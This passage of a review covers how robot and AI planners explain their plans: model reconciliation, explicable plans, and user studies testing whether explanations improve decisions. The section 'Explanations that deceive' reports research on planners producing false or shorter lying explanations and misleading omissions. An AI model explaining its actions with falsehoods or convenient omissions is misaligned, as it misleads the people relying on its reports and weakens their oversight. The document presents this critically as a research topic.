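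In the parent's case, suppose the match lasts from five to seven, dinner has to be ready at seven, and cooking takes an hour. The program could report that both are possible if dinner is an hour later. This is useful, but she gets it only if the developers have listed dinner time among the limits that can change. If they listed only the size of the car, the program would find no solution, and she might wrongly conclude that there was none. Eifler tested how quickly programs can compute such answers, but her user study covered only the conflicts.

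Some questions are more about the rules of the task than its limits. In the 2022 study, the researchers asked participants who had received no explanations what they would have liked to know. About 16% of the answers were about dependencies between goals, which the group with explanations could already ask about. Another 14% were about what was allowed, such as whether one truck could leave a package somewhere for another to pick up. Someone who wrongly believes that trucks can do this will think every package can be delivered, and will take a list of conflicts for a mistake by the planner.

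## Explaining a plan by correcting the user's picture of the task

A user who thinks that one truck can leave a package for another to collect needs to be told that the trucks can't do this. He can then probably see for himself why some packages stay behind. Model reconciliation finds such corrections automatically. A "model" here is a task description that a planner works from. The user judges the robot's plan using a different model from the one the robot planned with.

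Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They criticized earlier programs for explaining plans only in terms of the planner's own model, and compared this to a soliloquy. Such an explanation may suit an engineer who knows the model well, but it gives a user with an outdated map a sound argument based on premises he doesn't share.

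### Four routes and five differences

Suppose the delivery robot has to reach Room 12 while builders are at work in the office building. The dispatcher's map is out of date:

| Route | Minutes | Dispatcher's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | open | blocked |
| B | 8 | blocked | clear |
| D | 12 | open | blocked |
| E | 6 | blocked in the first half only | blocked in the second half only |

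The robot plans to take B, the only route that is actually open. This plan looks impossible to the dispatcher, who sees A as the obvious choice.

Let Mᴿ be the robot's model and Mᴴ the user's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which counts as infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and C\*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. The robot's plan π\* is optimal in its own model, so C(π\*, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ). The task is to find a set of corrections E such that the plan is also optimal in the corrected user model, written here as Mᴴ + E:

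C(π\*, Mᴴ + E) = C\*(Mᴴ + E)

To list the possible corrections, the program breaks each model into single statements, such as "A is blocked at the start" or "driving requires a tucked arm". Each correction brings the user's model closer to the robot's by adding one statement that the robot's model contains or removing one that it doesn't. The two maps above differ in five statements, one each about A, B and D, and two about E.

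An explanation that satisfies the equation is complete. Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation, and only one of them can fall short of this:

- A **plan patch** contains the differences that concern the actions in the plan.
- A **model patch** contains all the differences.
- A **minimally complete explanation** is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal for the user.
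- A **minimally monotonic explanation** is the smallest set that makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal whichever of the remaining differences the user learns about later.

For the dispatcher, they work out like this:

| Explanation | Corrections | Routes he then thinks are open | Does B look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | A (5), D (12) | No, it looks blocked |
| Plan patch | B is clear | A (5), B (8), D (12) | No, A looks faster |
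| Minimally complete | B is clear, A is blocked | B (8), D (12) | Yes |
| Minimally monotonic | B is clear, A is blocked, the second half of E is blocked | B (8), D (12) | Yes, and it will stay that way |
| Model patch | all five | B (8) | Yes |

The plan patch shows that the robot can take B but not why it should. The minimally complete explanation adds the one fact that rules out the dispatcher's own choice. It works until a colleague correctly tells him that the first half of E is clear. He still wrongly thinks the second half is clear too, so E now looks like an open six-minute route and B looks like a mistake again. The monotonic explanation prevents this by including, from the start, the fact that the second half of E is not clear.

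The user's model can also differ from the robot's in what actions require or do. In the 2017 paper's example, a Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. A single action, "tuck", does both. A user who knows none of this sees no reason for the tucking. The minimally complete explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. But if she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, she will think the plan is missing a step to lower it. The monotonic explanation therefore says instead that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. It leaves out the arm requirement, so a program can't always get the monotonic explanation by adding facts to the minimally complete one.

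### Searching through possible beliefs

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts with the user's model and tries larger and larger sets of corrections until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. None of the five single corrections is enough for the dispatcher. Four leave B blocked on his map, and the fifth leaves A looking faster. Of the ten pairs, only "B is clear" and "A is blocked" together make the plan optimal. The program speeds up the search by first trying corrections that concern the robot's plan or the best plan in the user's model, so here it starts with the corrections about B and A.

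The search for a monotonic explanation starts with the robot's model and adds the user's mistakes to it to find which ones are harmless. Believing that D is open is harmless because D takes 12 minutes. Believing that the first half of E is blocked is harmless because the second half is actually blocked. The two mistakes are also harmless together. Each of the other three makes B look blocked or slower than another route, so the program skips every combination that contains one of them. It tests only 7 of the 32 possible models, and the explanation corrects the three harmful mistakes.

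Each test requires finding the best plan in a new model, so the process soon becomes slow. Chakraborti and colleagues tried the method on standard planning problems, simulating the user's model by randomly deleting parts of the action descriptions. In one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18.5 seconds with three differences between the models and almost two hours with ten. The explanations were often short. In a set of block-stacking problems with ten differences, a complete explanation needed only two or three corrections and a monotonic one needed three to five. But in a set of delivery problems with five differences, the user needed four or all five corrections.

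A faster version replaces the search for the best plan with three simpler checks. The robot's plan must work in the corrected model, either it must be more efficient there than in the user's original model or the plan the user expected must fail there, and every action in the robot's plan must contribute something. For two of the delivery problems, this version returned three corrections when five were necessary. It would also fail the dispatcher, because "B is clear" passes all three checks and the program would stop there, leaving him thinking that A is faster.

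The same approach can explain why a task has no plan. Sarwar applies it to hybrid systems, where a user may see a path to the goal that the real system doesn't allow. His program examines the possible paths and uses linear programming to test whether they are feasible given quantities that change continuously, such as a water level. If they aren't, it looks for an irreducible infeasible set, the equivalent of a minimal conflict for the system's limits.

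### Doing what the user expects

A robot can avoid having to explain itself by choosing an explicable plan, one that already looks right to the user. The plan has to work in the robot's model and be optimal or nearly optimal in the user's model. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* treats explicable behavior and explanation as two ways to close the gap between what the robot does and what the user expects.

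Sometimes no explicable plan exists, as when the dispatcher expects the robot to take route A, which is blocked. The robot can also compromise with a balanced plan, correcting only some of the user's mistakes and acting as the user would then expect. If D were really open, the robot could say only that A is blocked and take D, which would be the best route on the dispatcher's corrected map. This would take one fewer correction but four more minutes.

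Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study*, measured the trade-off on maps of a damaged building:

| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | none | 16 |

On these figures, a robot that always did what people expected would incur nearly three times the necessary cost. However, the averages come from different sets of maps. The optimal plans could appear on all 12 maps in the study and the other two kinds on at most six, so some of the difference may be due to the maps.

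An explicable plan also leaves the user's mistakes uncorrected. If the robot makes the same trip every day, it takes the detour every day, whereas it would have to correct the user's map only once. The explicable plan makes more sense for a single trip, or when the robot can barely send messages.

Early programs that weighed explanations against detours while planning were too slow to be practical. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues reports that a newer method makes weighing them computationally no harder than ordinary planning.

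### Two studies with a search-and-rescue robot

The 2018 paper describes two studies of whether people explain plans in this way and whether such explanations help them. Both studies used an imaginary search after a disaster. A robot inside a building knows where the rubble is, while its human commander outside has a map made before the disaster.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the plan, the true map and their teammate's faulty map, and explained the plan by marking changes on the faulty map. Twelve people had to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible. Of the researchers' own types of explanation, the first group's marked maps mostly matched model patches, which pass on every difference, while the second group's mostly matched minimally complete explanations.

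People can find minimal explanations when asked to be brief, but they didn't prefer them otherwise. The first group may have marked every difference between the maps because there were few and nobody was in a hurry. Most of the explanations were corrections to a map, which is unsurprising because the researchers had given participants a map to correct. Participants agreed more strongly that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words.

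Some participants went beyond the four types. A few compared the costs of the plan and its alternatives, or ruled out particular routes the teammate might have in mind. Others didn't mention that an obstacle was absent when the teammate could infer this from an earlier trip. If the dispatcher has seen the robot arrive by route B, he knows that B is clear and only needs to hear about A.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander in a game with the same 12 maps. They knew their own map might be wrong. They saw a plan on it and had to decide whether the plan was optimal or only workable. They could first ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or they could skip the plan. Players gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. If a plan needed an explanation, the program chose at random among a plan patch,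 a model patch and a minimally complete explanation.

People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer. With some of the plan patches, the right answer was that the plan worked but wasn't clearly the best, and people usually saw this. They were therefore checking the plan against the corrected map, not just approving any plan that came with an explanation. Most also rated the explanations as helpful and easy to understand.

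Participants asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable, but still did so about a third of the time. In theory, they had no reason to ask, because such a plan was already optimal on their own map, but this assumes that users can find the best plan as well as the planner can. The researchers attributed the extra requests to the caution that the scoring encouraged and to the effort of working out the best route by eye.

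The evidence is limited. The first group consisted of students recruited by email, and the second was aged 19 to 31. All the differences concerned rubble on a map, which is easier to show than a fact about what an action does. Every group received explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations improved people's judgment. Participants were told they would lose 400 points for approving an unworkable plan, but all the plans were workable, so nobody had the chance to catch a bad one.

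The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It reports requests for 382 plans that needed explaining, but 27 people with 12 maps each make only 324. It also gives two different counts, four and five, for the maps on which a plan patch couldn't prove the plan optimal. The main result probably still holds, but small differences in the percentages are weak evidence.

### When nobody knows what the user believes

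In 2017, the researchers assumed that the program had the user's model of the task in the same format as the robot's, but real users don't supply such a model. They may not share the robot's vocabulary either, because many learned systems, as Sreedharan and colleagues note, develop internal representations that don't translate directly into human terms.

If the program can narrow the user's beliefs to a few possibilities, it can look for an explanation that works for all of them. It may then tell the dispatcher that A is blocked even if he already knows, but this does little harm. The 2020 survey describes this method and two others. One estimates the user's model from the alternative plan he suggests. The other uses no user model and learns from examples which information makes people accept a robot's actions.

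*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) instead assigns a weight to each statement the user may believe. A higher weight means the program treats the statement as more certain. Every possible situation gets a score of e^w, where w is the total weight of the statements true in it. Dividing a situation's score by the sum of all the scores gives that situation's probability.

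Suppose the program gives a weight of 2 to each of three statements: "A is open", "if A is blocked, B is the best route" and "if A is open, B is not the best route". There are four possible situations:

| Is A blocked? | Is B best? | Total weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 6 | 77.6% |
| no | yes | 4 | 10.5% |
| yes | yes | 4 | 10.5% |
| yes | no | 2 | 1.4% |

By this estimate, the dispatcher gives B a 21% chance of being the best route. If he learns that A is blocked, only the last two rows remain and the chance rises to 10.5 / 11.9, or 88%.

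Raising this number is not enough, because the dispatcher gives "A is blocked" a probability of only 12% and may not believe it. The definition therefore uses two sets of statements. The first comes from the robot's model and makes the conclusion more probable for the user. The second consists of the user's own statements that the robot denies, and denying them must make the first set more probable. Here, the robot would say that A is blocked and that the dispatcher's belief that route A is open is out of date. Vasileiou and colleagues also score explanations by how much they support the conclusion and how believable they are on their own.

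This approach handles uncertainty about the user only if the probabilities are roughly right, and the program needs them before it starts. The researchers tested how well their algorithms ran on benchmark problems, but only a study with users could show whether the probabilities match what real people believe.

A much simpler user model may be enough to decide when to explain. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) deals with robots that store their beliefs, goals and current plans explicitly. For each action, the program keeps a list of the next actions a user would expect. If the robot is about to do something that isn't on the list, it explains itself and adds the action to the list. For example, a robot that unexpectedly heads for the dishwasher would explain that the door is closed and that it is going to open it. The program can keep separate lists for different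 users. Like the system that shortens its explanations for returning users, this program relies on people taking in an explanation the first time.

### When the user is right

The original method treats the robot's model as the truth, so every correction moves the user toward it. Vasileiou and colleagues keep this assumption and consider it reasonable because the explanation comes from the robot's point of view, and the robot has no better information. But suppose a cleaner has just cleared route A and the dispatcher watched her do it. The program would still find "A is blocked" in the robot's model and present it as a correction. The dispatcher would know the explanation was wrong but have no way to fix the map.

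The 2017 paper mentions in passing that the user could respond by negotiating over the robot's model. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, turn this into a procedure. They assume that neither side starts with a complete model. A dialogue begins when the person interrupts the robot, or when the robot detects the person doing something it didn't predict. A language model conducts the dialogue to find out which facts each side is missing, and the program updates the robot's planning model accordingly.

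The wheelchair-mounted arm built by Besch and colleagues also lets the user overrule the robot, but only about the current scene. It doesn't need a formal model of the user's beliefs to do this. Teaching the robot a new kind of object or a new skill often takes an expert. The system schedules one action at a time. Model reconciliation started with the question of why a longer plan is optimal, and the researchers leave explaining that to future work.

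Letting both sides correct each other raises the question of whom to believe when they disagree. The dispatcher may be right about A because he saw it a minute ago, or wrong because he is remembering how it was yesterday. A dialogue can reveal the disagreement, but someone may still have to go and look at the corridor.

Some disagreements are about preferences rather than facts. The dispatcher may know that B is the fastest open route and still not want the robot there, because it passes a room where people are taking an exam. Krarup and colleagues point out that model reconciliation would still apply if preferences were counted as part of the model. But it would move the dispatcher's preferences toward the robot's, when the robot should be adapting to his. Their own method suits this case better, since he can forbid route B and see what the planner offers instead.

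### Explanations that deceive

The rule that every correction must agree with the robot's model also keeps the explanations honest. Chakraborti and colleagues warned in 2017 that without this rule, a planner could produce explanations that are false according to its own model. According to the 2020 survey, Chakraborti and Kambhampati showed in two 2019 papers how to relax the rule to make the method generate lies.

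Suppose that A is actually open and the robot chose B because of a planning error. The robot could still say, "B is clear and A is blocked," just as it would if A were blocked, and the plan would look equally good. The explanation makes sense in both cases, so the dispatcher would have to check A to tell them apart.

A lie can also be shorter than the truth. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe a rescuer who takes a winding path because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. An honest explanation has to mention all of them. Falsely saying that one particular door is blocked would satisfy a teammate at once, and rescuers may need to keep messages short.

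They put this case and others to 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and the third imagined misleading a robot. Across all the cases, opinions tended to split for and against. People were fairly open to the white lie about the door, and about 60% approved when it was told to a robot. When they heard that the teammate would probably find out, the approval disappeared unless the teammate was a robot.

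These answers are weak evidence of how users would react to being deceived, because nobody in the study was deceived. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a hypothetical robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains the purchase by saying that the old cup was dirty or that it is the owner's birthday. The paper predicts that most people would be furious if they found out. It also warns that a robot's explanations would be worthless if it only told lies.

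The same participants objected much less to an explanation that was true but that the planner hadn't used. When the explanation was that the left and right parts of the building aren't connected on the upper part of the map, only 15% of those with a human teammate objected. This explanation is a justification in Miller's sense, since it supports the plan without reporting how the planner found it.

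Leaving things out is harder to judge. The minimally complete explanation contains nothing false, but it leaves the dispatcher believing that D is open. Chakraborti and colleagues defend this kind of selection by pointing out that students learn Newton's physics in high school and Einstein's only later. For the robot's trip they are right, because D would be too slow anyway. But the dispatcher may use his map for other things, and he would need to know that D is closed before sending someone down it with a heavy cart that afternoon.

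Developers can guard against outright lies by having a separate program compare each statement with the robot's model before the user hears it. The check would catch a false claim about A if the model listed A as open. It would miss false claims that came from errors in the model or from changes the robot's operators had made to the model to suit the plan.

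## Whether explanations improve users' decisions

Even if a program has checked every statement in an explanation, the dispatcher may approve the same plans he would have approved without it. The argument that explanations help him decide has four premises:

1. The explanation reports what determined the system's decision.
2. The user understands the explanation.
3. This understanding lets the user predict what the system will do, or judge whether its plan is good.
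4. The user then accepts good plans and rejects bad ones more often than he would have without the explanation.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers can change the stated reason and check whether the decision changes. To test whether people understand it, researchers need to ask questions with right and wrong answers rather than collect ratings. Testing prediction requires questions about situations the explanation didn't cover. For the last premise, researchers need to record which good and bad plans people accept with and without explanations.

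Few studies come close to testing whether explanations improve users' decisions. The study of trees and text tested prediction, and the studies of team summaries mostly tested whether people could find facts in a chart. The 2022 study of goal conflicts included a group without explanations but measured points. In the search-and-rescue studies, every plan was workable.

### Accepting more plans and judging them better

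Suppose the dispatcher reviews 100 plans, of which 80 are good. Without explanations, he accepts 70% of both the good and the bad plans. The table compares this with his decisions under two kinds of explanation. One makes him more confident in every plan, so he accepts 90% of both the good and the bad plans. The other helps him tell good plans from bad.

| | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Correct decisions |
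|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 56 | 14 | 6 | 62 |
| Explanations that raise confidence | 72 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| Explanations that help him tell plans apart | 60 | 6 | 14 | 74 |

With more confidence, he makes 12 more correct decisions but also approves four more bad plans. His judgment is no better than before, and he gains only because most plans are good. He would make 80 correct decisions by approving every plan unread. If only half the plans were good, he would make 50 correct decisions at either acceptance rate.

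With the confidence-raising explanations, users accept 16 more good plans but also four more bad ones. The explanations are therefore worth having only if accepting a bad plan does less than four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This may be true when a bad plan makes a parcel late, but it is unlikely when the plan is for an oil well.

The last two rows have the same total number of correct decisions, so a study has to report separately how often people accept good plans and bad plans. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that explanations supporting an AI's prediction cause over-reliance, because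 people tend to believe a long, plausible text without examining it closely.

### Working out what an agent wants

In October 2025, Towers and colleagues published a demanding test of the premise about prediction. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it scored best by dying quickly.

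The 100 participants, recruited through Prolific, each answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and participants chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct | Rated ease, 1 to 5 | Rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
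| Video of the agent in a similar moment during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The two explanations that looked further ahead did best, but only the video was clearly better than guessing for every goal. With the reward forecast, people were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that tried to die, which they could recognise by a minus sign because no other agent had negative rewards. They averaged about 30% for the other three goals. With the highlighted picture, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues think that, for a given goal, the neural network relied on different parts of the screen from the ones people considered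 important.

People's accuracy did not correlate with how easy they rated an explanation or how well they felt they understood it. They felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, although they were right barely half as often with the sentence. They rated the reward forecast lowest for both ease and understanding, although it came second for accuracy.

Participants were also overconfident. With the highlighted picture, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers and got about 24% of those right. With the sentence about the next action, they were very confident in 48 answers and got 21% of those right. A dispatcher with this kind of confidence would not know which decisions to recheck.

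Every question came with an explanation, so the study ranks the four types without showing that any of them helps. A group without explanations might have scored above the 25% expected from guessing, because people can form an idea of the goal from the picture of the game. The most successful explanation was a clip of the agent playing, and a randomly chosen clip might have worked just as well. The researchers also report that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and that the agents sometimes made poor moves for their goals, which would make any explanation harder to use.

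### A robot scout with a faulty camera

An older experiment provides better evidence about decisions. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, had people search a simulated town with a robot scout in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart the mission.

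One version of the robot was always right. The other had a camera that could miss gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. It was wrong about one time in six.

Some participants heard only the robot's verdict. For others, it added its confidence, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or reported what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. A program took this information from the same model that the robot used to make its decisions, which gives the explanations a good claim to be faithful. These are the results for the robot with the faulty camera:

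| | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Trust in the robot's ability, 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |

Both types of explanation significantly improved decisions, mission outcomes and trust, but did not significantly affect how often people followed the robot. For the robot that was always right, explanations had no significant effect on any measure.

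People trusted a faulty robot much more when it explained itself. Their average trust was close to the 6.39 that the perfect robot earned without explanations. Despite this higher trust, they cannot have simply obeyed the faulty robot, because always obeying it would have made them right about 83% of the time and they did better than that. Participants without explanations did worse than 83%.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how selective people were. Following a correct recommendation counts equally toward the share of correct decisions and the share of decisions that followed the robot, so these cases cancel out when one share is subtracted from the other. What remains depends on b, the proportion of wrong recommendations that people followed:

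share correct − share that followed the robot = 0.167 × (1 − 2b)

| | Followed correct recommendations | Followed wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78% | 57% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |
| Sensor readings | 91% | 34% |

People with explanations accepted more good advice and less bad advice, as the last premise requires. The figures are approximate because people who died in the simulation searched some buildings again, which changed the proportion of wrong recommendations they received.

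The same researchers tried another explanation in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016). (A POMDP is a model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is uncertain.) The robot reported findings from only its chemical sensor and camera. In a first analysis, participants who received this explanation rated their understanding significantly higher than people without explanations did, but they made correct decisions only 74.0% of the time. Someone who had worked out that the camera was unreliable still couldn't tell whether a particular building was safe, because the explanation left out the microphone, which gave a second source of evidence about gunmen.

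The confidence figure had the opposite weakness. It led to good decisions but did not show which part of the robot was broken, although people who received it also felt they understood how the robot made decisions. It would be enough for a robot scout's teammate, but not for an engineer trying to find the faulty camera.

The two papers report matching figures for the groups they share and seem to describe the same participants, so the second does not independently confirm the first. According to the second paper, the people without explanations took part in an earlier round than those given the robot's confidence or all three sensor readings, and the two rounds may have attracted different kinds of people. The researchers also excluded participants with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. Of the 25 people planned for the group with a faulty robot and confidence figures,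 19 remained. If the missing six had been right only 71.9% of the time, the group's average would still have been about 87%, so these exclusions probably don't explain the result.

### Recent experiments with wrong plans and advice

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging correctly. On average, they judged 1.52 of two plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them, a significant difference.

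However, the explanations told people whether the plan was correct. For example, one explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot had not moved ball 4 to room 1. Without explanations, the same participants had to work out for themselves whether a plan was correct. The study therefore compares how well people judge plans on their own with how well they do when given the answer. Even when given the answer, they misjudged about 12% of the plans. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. A program that could reliably give such verdicts could reject bad plans before the dispatcher saw them.

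Knowing about a possible fault doesn't always change what people do either. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied a healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. Participants were more likely to follow the robot than the person's memory, and many did so even when they suspected the robot had malfunctioned or been tampered with. This happened whether the robot was more or less open about how it worked.

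Some bad plans are also hard to recognize in advance. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) describes a math problem with two plans. Every user picked the plan that looked well organized but led to a wrong answer over the one that led to the right answer but had an unnecessary last step.

Judging the plan correctly may still not prevent failures. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) examined 717 everyday tasks for which a language-model agent had a plan with the highest quality score. In 235 of them (33%), the agent got the wrong result, usually because it chose an invalid action or filled in a detail incorrectly. A user who correctly approved all 717 plans would still have had to monitor the agent while it worked to catch those failures.

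### When people want an explanation from a robot

Explanations take time, so a robot should not explain every step. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos of seven types of situation, ranging from successful interactions to errors, and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. *When, What, and How to Explain?*, a summary of this research, lists robot errors, tasks the robot cannot do, and uncertain decisions among the situations where users want explanations.

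In a survey of 33 people, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* found that each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, enough to raise an even chance to about 77%. Participants found short explanations that named the relevant circumstances most useful, rating them 4.38 out of 5 on average. Explanations that named only an action or a general goal scored below 1.6, and those that listed many of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88.

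A robot's gestures may not be enough to explain its failure. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) tested reactions such as the robot shaking its head when it could not hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. Participants thought the robot should explain itself whichever reaction they saw. In *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, Han, Yanco and Phillips studied a similar scene with 366 people.

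But people's requests for explanations are a poor guide to which plans need checking. The dispatcher whose map wrongly shows route A as open will ask why the robot is taking route B, even though B is the right choice. If a planning error sends the robot down A, the plan will match his expectations and he will probably approve it without asking. A robot that reports its uncertainty unprompted could catch some of these errors, but only if it registers any uncertainty. The faulty scout did, because its microphone and camera readings sometimes conflicted.

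### What a convincing test needs

Researchers have tested relatively few explanation methods on people. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining learned agents, of which only 16 included user studies. Those studies often lack several things needed for a convincing test of whether explanations improve decisions.

A study of whether explanations improve users' decisions should include a group without explanations. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, during the same period, and analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to. Both groups should also have the same amount of time. Otherwise, people with explanations may do better only because they looked at the plans for longer.

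Some of the plans must be bad but look plausible. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, planted errors that an AI could make by misreading the task or reasoning incompletely, rather than obvious mistakes. For a depot, a route over a bridge that is too weak for the truck would make a better test than a route to the wrong city. The program should explain the bad plans just as it explains the good ones, without any hint from the researchers about which are which.

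A study must also include enough bad plans to detect an effect. If explanations reduce the acceptance of bad plans from 70% to 50%, the study needs about 93 judgments of bad plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 5% significance level. When one plan in five is bad, each group has to judge about 465 plans.

An evaluation should measure users' decisions, with good and bad plans counted separately, and the time users spend on them. Suppose explanations help the dispatcher tell good plans from bad, as in the last row of the first table, but take him an extra minute per plan. He spends 100 more minutes to stop eight more bad plans, or 12.5 minutes for each. That is worthwhile if a bad plan strands a truck for half a day, but not if it delays one parcel by five minutes. In an emergency, even a short explanation may take too long. Nayyar et al. (2020) point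 out that a robot guiding people out of a building could put them at greater risk by stopping to explain itself.

Finally, the participants should be people who do the job in question. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI recommendations and identified 60 actions the participants would take using 12 kinds of information. The researchers suggest that developers state which action each piece of information should lead to, then test whether it does. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, could think only of trusting the system more. In a study, that would appear as higher acceptance, with no sign of better judgment.

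The setting also matters. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tried out automatically generated explanations outside the laboratory. They write that most research on robots' explanations uses controlled environments, and often explanations that the researchers picked by hand.

Experts are scarce, so studies with online workers are a reasonable first step. Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people online, paying each $10 for a session of up to 90 minutes, and chose a task that needed no military training. Only one of the 140 people they analyzed was on active military service. Such studies can screen out explanations that hardly anybody understands before experts spend time on them. But experts may react differently. An experienced dispatcher may notice the weak bridge without help, which leaves less for an explanation to improve, or may benefit more from a technical explanation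 than a novice would.

The scarcity of experts is also no reason to leave out a comparison group or bad plans, since a study with online workers can include both at little extra cost. A study also needs fewer experts if each judges many plans. Ten dispatchers who each review 100 routes, 20 of them bad, would make 200 judgments of bad plans. If a program randomly showed explanations for half the routes, about 100 of those judgments would be made with explanations and 100 without. The researchers would need somewhat more judgments than that, because one person's judgments tend to be alike. What the dispatchers learned from the explained routes might also help them with the others, which would make the explanations look less useful than they were. Someone would also have to keep the bad routes from being used.
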